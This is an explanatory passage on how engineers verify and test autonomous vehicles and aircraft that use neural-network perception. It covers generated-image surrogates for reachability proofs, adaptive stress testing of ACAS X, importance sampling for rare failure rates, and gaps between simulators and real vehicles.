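Reachability analysis fails at its first step when the loop includes a camera, because nobody can write down every picture that a given set of states might produce. For a very simple scene, the pictures can be computed from geometry. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, model a runway as two line segments and the camera of a landing aircraft as an ideal pinhole. They write this camera as a neural network with weights set by hand and join it to the controller, so that a verifier can analyse both together. They criticise learned models of the camera because nobody can guarantee that these match it. But their model has no shadows, clouds or worn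 paint, and shadows were one cause of TaxiNet's errors.

Katz and colleagues instead learned a model of the pictures from data. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks together. One, the generator, is trained to produce pictures that the other can't tell from real ones, while the other is trained to tell them apart. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables that represent everything else that can change in the picture. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, whose outputs existing verifiers can bound. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. They also proved that if it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

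The team's choices affected which pictures those proofs cover. They trained a generator on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. It was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a smaller one to imitate it. When the smaller one produced strange pictures near the limits of the latent variables, they narrowed the limits from ±1 to ±0.8.

To check what the generator covers, the researchers calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture the generator can make. This exposed a flaw in an alternative generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it would have ignored the dashes. But the check used the training pictures, so it gives little evidence about how well the generator covers pictures from elsewhere on the runway or from another day.

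#### Too much slack for a braking car

Cai and colleagues found that this method was too imprecise for harder problems because it introduces two errors. Within each step, it loses the connection between the state and the command, as in the speed example above. After each step, it replaces the computed set with all the grid cells that the set touches. They reduced the first error by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together, and the second by unrolling two or three steps before returning to the grid. In the taxiing system, the region where the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. The two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for one step.

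The braking benchmark divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. Analysing one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that is almost stationary and nearly 60 metres away. Such a car moves less than about a centimetre in one step, but the set of states it could reach still touches the next cell. The analysis must then assume that the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the edge nearest the obstacle. Repeating this moves the car 0.6 metres per step in the analysis until it hits the obstacle.

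Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells. That left 3,868 cells, or 38.7 per cent, undecided.

The proof was easier when the controller chose a new command ten times a second instead of twenty. The number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7 per cent, but the undecided share fell to 7.4 per cent, because the car moves further between decisions and the rounding to cells matters less. An engineer who judged controllers by how much a verifier can prove about them might therefore choose the less safe one.

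### The stochastic world model

In a September 2026 study, Akinwande and colleagues changed both the generator and the proof procedure. The braking generator, a GAN, has four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Because a GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, nobody can say what weather or light these values correspond to. They replaced the GAN with a stochastic world model, a network that generates what the camera would see and whose latent variables are physical quantities. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

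The car's state determines the layout of the picture, and the latent variable z changes only its appearance. At two points near the end of the network, the model adjusts its intermediate result h by

(1 + γ(z)) × h + β(z)

where γ and β are simple linear functions of z. This brightens, darkens or shifts each channel as a whole and doesn't move objects around. The multiplication is the only unusual operation for a verifier, which can enclose it between straight-line bounds. For example, if two quantities x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least x + y − 1 and at most x.

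The team recorded 13,056 pictures from 240 drives in one town of the CARLA simulator and trained the model on 150 of those drives. The finished model has 28,591 parameters and trained in about 30 seconds. The team compared its pictures with those from drives it had not seen, using a similarity score on which identical pictures get 1:

| Pictures | Generator | Parameters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
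| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |

The colour comparison somewhat favours the world model, because the world model was given the sun's true height for each picture while the GAN's latent variables stayed at their middle values. The braking GANs' training pictures are also unpublished and may have shown different scenes.

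#### Deciding the cells

The proof procedure starts with methods that need little computation. For each cell, it simulates 5,000 random starting states and latent values and marks the whole cell unsafe if any run ends in a collision. It then applies forward analysis to the remaining cells, splitting each into as many as 36 pieces if necessary (144 for three of the greyscale cells), followed by symbolic and backward analysis. The greyscale result uses Cai and colleagues' original GAN, so both verifiers were applied to the same problem. The colour result uses the world model.

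| Method that decided the cell | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis (safe) | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and splitting (safe) | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis (safe) | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis (safe) | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure classified all 10,000 greyscale cells, 6,536 as safe and 3,464 as unsafe. Almost all of the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided turned out to be safe, so the cause was imprecision in the analysis, not a fault in the controller. Backward analysis contributed most. Symbolic analysis decided only three cells, and the team doesn't yet know why.

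Most of the unsafe cells also reveal little about the network, because no controller could prevent a collision from them. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so the car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By the same arithmetic, a collision is unavoidable from about 32 per cent of the state space, and the unsafe cells make up 34.6 per cent. Some of the difference arises because a whole cell counts as unsafe if a single run from it fails. The controller therefore seems to brake almost as well as the car allows, at least when its input comes from the GAN.

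In the colour version, the procedure decided 8,175 cells, or just over 80 per cent, and had not started on 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The last cells will probably take the most computation, since on the greyscale benchmark the first 80 per cent took 160 GPU-hours and the rest about 880. The team estimates 3,600 GPU-hours for the whole colour benchmark.

#### The cost of attention layers

The colour result required another change. The original perception network contains attention layers, which let each part of a picture influence how the network processes every other part. Verifiers still bound these layers loosely, so the team replaced the network with one that uses only convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. They then compared how many cells the procedure could prove safe in about 10 GPU-hours with each type of network:

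| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The network that estimates distance most accurately is the hardest to verify. A developer who wants a proof currently has to either accept errors more than twice as large or use about twelve times as much computing per cell.

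### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the surrogate system, in which the generator has replaced the camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects this surrogate to the original system. The similarity of 0.823 is an average over test pictures, so it does not limit how much the perception network's output could differ between a camera picture and a generated one. The test pictures also come from the CARLA simulator, so even a perfect score would not show how well the simulator matches a real road.

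Within the surrogate, the guarantee holds for every sun height between 0 and 90 degrees, even if the height changes at every step. It therefore covers persistent errors, which the models built from measured error rates mostly leave out. But the colour model varies only the sun, so the proof doesn't cover rain, fog, dirt on the lens or other kinds of obstacle unless they happen to produce the same pictures. The greyscale proof is complete, but nobody can specify which conditions it covers.

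The pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and the system has two state variables because the vehicle ahead never moves. If it could move, and its speed were also divided into 100 intervals, there would be a million cells. At the greyscale benchmark's average time per cell, processing them would take one GPU about 12 years.

Rounding leaves a smaller gap in the proofs. The verifier calculates its bounds with 32-bit numbers, and the team doesn't claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors in that calculation. To catch such errors, they recorded where 32-bit and 64-bit results differed.

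Engineers can check an unsafe cell more easily than a safe one. They can recreate its starting distance, speed and sun height in CARLA and see whether the car still crashes when given the simulator's own pictures. A safe cell has no single run to replay, so they would have to show that the generator leaves out no picture that matters.

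## Finding likely failures and estimating how often they occur

Most systems are too large for a complete proof, so engineers still depend on simulation. A falsification search can find a counterexample, but in traffic some crash is nearly always possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so finding it reveals little about the one being tested.

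Engineers want to know which failures are likely and how often failures occur overall. The Stanford AI Lab treats these as separate problems from falsification. Both require a disturbance model, a probability distribution over everything the controller can't choose, such as sensor noise, wind and the behaviour of other drivers.

### Rewarding the likely routes

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learner to control the environment. At each time step t, the simulator is in some state sₜ and the learner picks a disturbance xₜ, which has probability p(xₜ | sₜ) under the disturbance model. The learner's task is to

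maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Reinforcement learners add rewards up, so the method replaces the product with a sum of logarithms:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus, or zero |
| The run ends without a failure | minus the miss distance |

The miss distance measures how close a run came to failing, so the learner can use it to improve its search before it has found any failure. Suppose a crash can follow either from two bouts of braking by the lead car, each with probability 0.1, or from one swerve with probability 0.001. The reward is 2 × ln 0.1 = −4.6 for the braking and ln 0.001 = −6.9 for the swerve, so training favors the braking.

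Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no single failure can be more probable than the most likely one. The total probability of failure can still be much higher, because a million different routes to a crash, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to one in a thousand.

### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state could not be observed. The learner therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, since the same seeds always reproduce the same run. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100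 feet vertically.

The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time. Some failures came from the simulated pilots' five-second response delay. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb was below the other aircraft when the climb began. The system coordinates three aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

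The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then picked the worst plausible manoeuvres, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In a separate test, a later prototype had a near collision in about 0.017 per cent of nearly 6 million simulated encounters.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, rewards a failure in one and penalises a failure in the other. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace, by searching 2,700 encounters in each direction and keeping the ten best routes from each:

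| Fails | Does not fail | Failures among 27,000 routes | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The routes from one encounter can be near copies of each other, so the counts of 39 and 28 are weak evidence about which system is safer. The individual cases are more useful. ACAS X alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary warnings, and in some of its failures the aircraft were climbing or descending too fast for a late warning to work.

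### TaxiNet under small disturbances

After TaxiNet's 400 good runs, Julian and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to look for changes to the pictures that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Each picture has 128 pixels, too many for the learner to set individually. Instead, each second it chose a limit on how much any pixel could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a sign for the direction of the steering error. Marabou, a neural network verifier, then found the change within that limit that shifted the steering most in that direction. The team assumed that the signed limit follows a normal distribution centred on zero.

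| Size of change | Result | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure found | – | – |
| 0.027 | no failure found | – | – |
| 0.028 | left the taxiway | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | left the taxiway | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | left the taxiway | 11 | −98.1 |

At 0.040, always pushing the aircraft the same way was enough to make it reach the edge. At 0.035, the search had to find a less obvious route, which turned the aircraft right before turning it sharply left and crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When the team replayed the disturbances from other points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. When the team tried 5,000 random changes to each picture instead of using Marabou, the aircraft never moved more than 5 metres off centre.

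The likelihoods are harder to interpret. They match a standard deviation of 0.01, so even the weakest successful attack needs a disturbance of 2.8 standard deviations every second for 26 seconds. They are also probability densities, which depend on the unit of measurement. The table's figures use standard deviations as the unit for the disturbance, which makes the 11-step route the most likely. Using the pixel scale instead adds about 4.6 per step to the log-likelihood. This reverses the order of the two routes, giving −6.1 for the 26-step route and −47.5 for the 11-step route. Comparing densities is therefore safe only for routes with the same number of steps.

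The search can also miss the route that scores best under its own scoring. When the team offered the learner six disturbances instead of two, again up to 0.035, the best route it found took 46 steps and scored −249.5, even though the higher-scoring 21-step route was still available.

### Three divided by the number of runs

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is direct sampling. When no run fails, the 95 per cent bound of about 3/n follows from a short calculation. If each of n independent runs fails with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

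(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or nearly six years on one machine at a minute per run. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

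The runs also have to come from the right distribution of scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure probability as the chance that a scenario drawn at random from actual operation ends in failure. They warn that the usual formulas assume independent events and a constant rate, but a software update can change the rate. They also explain that fixing many failures may not make a vehicle much safer, because many faults rarely cause a failure. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

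Estimating a small rate takes even more runs than bounding it. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated moon lander 2 billion times to measure a failure rate of 5.6 in 10 million. This took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ under the disturbance model, and let f(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(τ)f(τ) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q, called the proposal, changes nothing:

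μ = Σ p(τ) f(τ) = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ)/q(τ)] × f(τ)

We can therefore draw N runs from q, give each the weight w = p/q, and estimate

μ ≈ (1/N) × (sum of the weights of the runs that failed).

Suppose the lead car brakes hard in one run in 1,000, and 2 per cent of those runs end in a collision. The true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no collisions. If the proposal makes the lead car brake hard in half the runs, each hard-braking run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs from the proposal, we would expect 5,000 hard stops and 100 collisions, giving an estimated rate of 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00002. The typical error is about 10 per cent, and ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to match it.

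Now suppose a pedestrian also steps out in one run in 1,000, and 8 per cent of those runs end in a collision. The true rate rises to 0.0001. If the proposal concentrates on braking and produces a pedestrian only once in a million runs, 10,000 runs will almost certainly include no pedestrian. The estimate then stays at about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, and nothing in the data reveals the error. If a pedestrian does appear and the car hits them, that run has a weight of 1,000 and the estimate jumps to 10 per cent. The method is still correct on average over many repeats of the experiment, but an engineer sees only one estimate.

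*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, uses a standard safeguard that mixes the original distribution into the proposal. If half the runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 2, which prevents the absurd estimate of 10 per cent. But 10,000 runs would still contain only about five pedestrians, and usually no collision with any of them.

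### Choosing disturbances from the current state

A good proposal is hard to design for a long run because it must cover the disturbances at every step. An autopilot test with six disturbances at each of 200 steps has 1,200 values to choose. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution for only the next set of disturbances. A run's weight is the product, over all steps, of the disturbances' original probability divided by their probability under the network's distribution.

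Their method, SPAIS, keeps a collection of runs and improves the network in rounds:

1. Simulate new runs with disturbances from the network.
2. Calculate each run's weight, giving some credit to runs that nearly fail.
3. Let each new run replace an old one, with a probability equal to the ratio of their weights (or 1 if the new weight is larger).
4. Adjust the network to make the runs in the collection more likely.

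The final estimate uses the simulations from every round. The team compared the methods with 50,000 simulations per estimate and ten estimates per system. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, also adjusts its proposal in rounds, but here it used the same distribution in every state. The last three columns give the average error as a share of the true rate:

| System | Failure rate | Random sampling | Cross-entropy | SPAIS |
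|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pendulum | 0.0020% | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.0059% | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0022% | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.0066% | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method only pushed it one way, so its estimates were about half the true failure rate. Because the estimates varied little between runs, repeating the analysis to check it would have made an engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

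SPAIS found both directions. Its 6 per cent error is about as small as this test can measure, because the "true" rate is itself an estimate, based on about 196 failures in 10 million random runs, with an uncertainty of roughly 7 per cent. None of the four tests included a camera and a perception network.

Adaptive multilevel splitting does not need a proposal distribution. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines it with robustness, which measures how close a run is to failing. The method estimates the chance that a run gets fairly close to failing, then the chance that such a run gets closer still, and multiplies the results. Six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a failure probability of one in a million. The method can miss failures that give no warning, because the early stages may discard the runs that would have led to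 them.

### Models that generate failures

A simple distribution can't easily represent several unrelated kinds of failure, so recent methods use generative models. DiFS, from Delecki and colleagues' diffusion study, trains a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use, to turn random noise into sequences of disturbances. In each round, the network generates sequences, the simulator measures their robustness, and the network trains again on the least safe ones.

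On the moon lander, 91 per cent of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, compared with 67 per cent for DiFS. But the adaptive stress testing runs matched only 3 per cent of 1,000 known failures closely, while the DiFS runs matched 88 per cent. A method can therefore cause failures in most of its runs and still miss almost all the ways a system fails. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 80 per cent coverage at a road intersection, where up to 21 per cent of the generated runs ended in a collision. The failures its method missed were very rare and involved unusual steering.

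To estimate a failure rate from generated failures, importance sampling also needs the probability with which the model generates each run. Normalizing flows are generative models that provide this probability directly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several flows together and pushes them apart so that they cover different kinds of failure. The method needs no failures to start from, and it accurately estimated very small probabilities on a set of reliability problems.

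*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an error bound that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of runs. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the procedure as finding the region where failures are likely, concentrating tests there and then certifying the failure rate.

### A commercial truck

Most of these tests use simple controllers. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive stress testing and DiFS on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, which chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random noise in that vehicle's position stands in for perception errors.

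| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The truck's planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple driver model crashed in 40 per cent of random runs, so the planner is much better. By the 3/n rule, the planner's collision rate is below 0.15 per cent for this manoeuvre and this noise. Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but they tended to follow a single pattern and required noise much less likely than in ordinary random runs. DiFS found only nine collisions, but with noise about as likely as in ordinary random runs.

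The team also checked which collisions the truck could have avoided. In four of the nine, it would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which its brakes could not do. They classified the other five as planner failures. This check helps separate contrived crashes from useful ones, although a planner might still have avoided one of the four by reacting earlier.

### The tails of the disturbance model

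Warner and colleagues assumed that the truck's sensor errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, instead of measuring the real noise. They treated this as the worst noise that the safety requirement permits, so a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

That argument works only if the size of the errors is all that matters. But errors that last, like those from glare, can be more dangerous than larger ones that average out.

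The shape of the distribution matters too, especially in its tails, the rare and extreme values at either end. Compare two models of a distance error, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre. One is a normal distribution and the other is a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails:

| Error greater than | Normal | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 m | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 950 |

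A few hundred measurements could not distinguish between these models at errors of 2 metres. If a crash requires an error of 5 metres, the choice of model changes the estimated crash rate by a factor of about 3,700, and running more simulations does not reduce that difference.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied this effect for events that happen when a sum of random inputs gets too large. They cut off the most extreme 0.1 per cent of each input's distribution and recalculated a probability of about 1 in 100,000. With the heaviest tails they tried, the estimate fell to a tiny fraction of the original, because a single huge value usually makes the sum too large and cutting off the tail removes such values. The effect was milder for normally distributed inputs, where the sum usually gets too large because many moderate values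 add up.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much data an analyst needs. For a sum of ten inputs and the same target probability, 1,000 observations gave rough but usable estimates when the tails were light. With heavy tails, similar accuracy took about a million. They conclude that with heavy tails, it is safest to collect many more observations than one divided by the target probability. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed, but not the number of observations. An engineer who wants to establish a rate of one in a million may still need several million observations of real sensor errors or real drivers.

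The disturbance model can also make failures look too likely. In some of the aircraft encounters, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Lee and colleagues say that this is even rarer in reality than in their model, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues any instruction, and the simulator did not include those warnings.

Engineers can at least check how much a result depends on such assumptions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varies the inputs of an accident model to see which ones matter, and notes that some may stay hard to measure because they concern very rare events. With importance sampling, this check takes little extra computation, because engineers can reweight the same runs for several disturbance models. In the braking example, if the lead car brakes hard three times as often as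 assumed, the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.006 and the estimate from 0.00002 to 0.00006, with no new simulations. But reweighting can't add the pedestrian if no pedestrian appeared in the original runs.

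## Differences between the model and the real system

An engineer can analyse a model correctly and still be wrong about the vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two kinds of error. If driving is easier in the simulator than in reality, the simulator hides real failures and gives engineers false confidence. A simulator can also raise false alarms, so engineers look for faults that the vehicle doesn't have.

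A false alarm is usually a counterexample that occurs in the model but not on the real vehicle, so repeating the run on the vehicle exposes it. False confidence comes from a low failure probability or a proof that holds only for the model. It is harder to detect because there is no particular run to repeat.

### The same tests in simulation and on a small car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems in a simulator and ran the same tests on a small real car with a camera and a depth sensor. The car had to stay in its lane and steer round two obstacles on an indoor track. One system was an end-to-end network trained on camera images from 50 laps of one room. The other was a modular system that grouped depth readings to find obstacles, then planned a path with conventional software.

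The team also tried two set-ups between simulation and reality. In the first, the real car moved round the track, but the driving system received simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the driving system received the car's real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

| System and test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
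|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Five of 29 runs (17 per cent) failed in simulation and seven of 29 (24 per cent) failed on the real car, but no run failed in both. An engineer who compared only the overall rates might have trusted a simulator that predicted none of the real failures.

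These rates come from small samples and a small-scale car, so they are weak evidence about full-size vehicles. But the intermediate set-ups make it possible to separate the causes of the differences between the model and the real car.

### Wrong dynamics

The simulated car had a turning radius of about 0.98 metres in both directions. With the same steering commands, the real car's turning radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The team suspects that the simulator was calibrated on right turns.

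Errors like this are especially serious for proofs, which cover only the motions that the equations allow. In the emergency braking benchmark, full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it can stop from 20 metres per second in 25.2 metres. For this model, a verifier could correctly certify that the car can stop safely from that speed when it starts 30 metres from the obstacle. If a wet road limits the deceleration to 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33.3 metres and hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. Akinwande and colleagues include a disturbance term for the motion in their general formulation, but set it to zero in both case studies. Their braking proof for the colour camera therefore assumes a single braking strength, although it covers every sun height.

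On the small car, inaccurate simulated dynamics did not explain the false alarms. With simulated images, the end-to-end network failed all five hard runs whether the car itself was simulated or real.

### Unrealistic sensor data

The simulated pictures had caused those failures, which disappeared once the network received real camera pictures with virtual obstacles added. With the modular system, the simulated sensor data instead hid failures. The real car failed half of its hard runs, while the simulated car failed none. When the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both settings, so the real failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

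The same simulator made one system look worse and the other look better, so an engineer can't correct for sensor errors simply by adding a safety margin to every result. A counterexample that depends on a simulated camera picture may be false, and error rates measured on simulated pictures may be too high or too low. Proofs that use a learned model of the camera have the same weakness.

*In the Driver's Seat*, a 2026 interview study of several companies, reports that engineers judged a simulator's realism by its purpose. A simulator that is adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. The results from the small car support this. The simulated and real paths of the modular system differed by 1.37 metres when perception was included and by 0.25 metres when it was excluded.

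### Road users who don't react

A simulator can replay recorded traffic, but the recorded drivers can't respond to anything new. If the car under test brakes earlier than the original car did, the replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and can run into it, although a human driver would probably have slowed down. Simulated drivers who always give way cause the opposite error by making a car that forces its way into gaps look safe.

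Errors in modeling other people's behavior affect failure probabilities most, because these depend on how often people take each action. Recordings of human traffic may not correct the errors, since people might behave differently around a driverless car. A proof can avoid the problem by allowing every physically possible reaction, but then it must allow an oncoming car to swerve into the driverless car at any time, so it can establish little about safety.

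Track tests have a similar problem. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a full-size self-driving car at a facility in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The team first used a simulator to vary when the dummy set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it waited. They then repeated selected tests on the track, where the dummy followed its programmed path, although a real pedestrian might have stepped back.

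Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations were unsafe, and one of the five ended in a collision. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3 per cent were safe, so the simulator missed unsafe behaviour in about one in 15 of these. Simulation and reality agreed much better here than for the small indoor car, but the results cover a single scenario. Because only eight runs were based on unsafe simulations, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent.

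### Situations outside the model

Searches, failure probabilities and hazard lists all leave out conditions that nobody thought to include. For learned components, these conditions can be as ordinary as a change in the surrounding scenery, which can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use.

The simulation of the small car's new room, for example, left out some of what the camera saw there. The network had learned to drive in a tidy laboratory with lane markings 10 centimetres wide. The new room had 3-centimetre markings, no central line, a different floor colour and a cluttered background. The team rebuilt this track in the simulator, using photographs of the real floor, and the network completed every simulated run. On the real track it left the road every time, after 37 per cent of the course on average. Lambertenghi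 and colleagues think that the simulator's unchanging visuals concealed the shift.

The modular system had no trouble in the new room, probably because its depth sensor does not depend on colours or backgrounds. An engineer therefore can't use one list of relevant conditions for every design.

### Retraining

After retraining, the vehicle has a different controller from the one that engineers analysed. Some results survive this better than others:

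- A hazard list mostly remains valid, because the losses and the control structure don't depend on the network's parameters.
- Engineers can quickly replay an old counterexample, but the new network may fail somewhere else. Extra pictures of the runway crossing helped TaxiNet there and made it worse on the rest of the runway.
- A failure probability needs new measurements or new runs.
- A proof lapses completely, since it bounds the outputs of one particular network.

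Engineers who replace the network can reuse some of the earlier analysis. The requirements that software derived for TaxiNet's estimates apply to any replacement network with the same controller. Akinwande and colleagues fitted their image generator to the images alone, so engineers could reuse it too. The verifier would still have to recompute its bounds, which takes the most computation.

Senczyszyn and colleagues repeat their hazard analysis after each change to the reward or the training. The analyst goes back to the breakdown of the mission, tests the controller again and revises the list of unsafe actions. The cycle ends when the controller meets all the safety criteria. This is sound advice, although a company that retrains every few weeks may struggle to follow it.

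A controller can also change without retraining. One engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* noted that a network may behave differently after it is converted to run on a vehicle's smaller computer, where size and response time matter more. An analysis of the development version would then describe a different network from the one in the vehicle.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

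Some newer simulators are learned from recordings instead of built from hand-made scenes. Many are world models, which are networks that predict sensor data after each action. These simulators might reduce the difference between simulated and real sensor data, but they are also learned components and can make their own mistakes.

*RealEngine* (2025), which rebuilds driving scenes from recordings, compares the paths that driving networks planned from real sensor data with those they planned from simulated versions of the same scenes. It reports that the two sets of paths differed in score by about 1 per cent. However, the plans did not affect what the networks saw next, and the other traffic did not react, so small errors could not build up. Similar average scores also don't show that the networks failed in the same scenes.

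*WorldFailBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence on failures, using robots that handle objects. It runs the same controllers in seven world models and in a reference environment, which is either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. A world model could match the reference on how often a controller succeeds and still misrepresent how the controller fails, at which stage, or under what conditions success turns into failure. An engineer might be able to use such a model to rank controllers, but not to find out what to fix.

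*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines robot world models that are insensitive to failure, which leads to false confidence when they are used for safety tests. The researchers tried to fix this by training the models further on failures. To check whether the improvement extended to new kinds of failure, they left one type out of the training and tested the models on it. The improvement carried over only partly when the omitted type was weak grips or early releases, and there were too few recorded slips to say much about how well it carried over to slips. This is a serious limitation because engineers most want a simulator to reveal failures that nobody has recorded.

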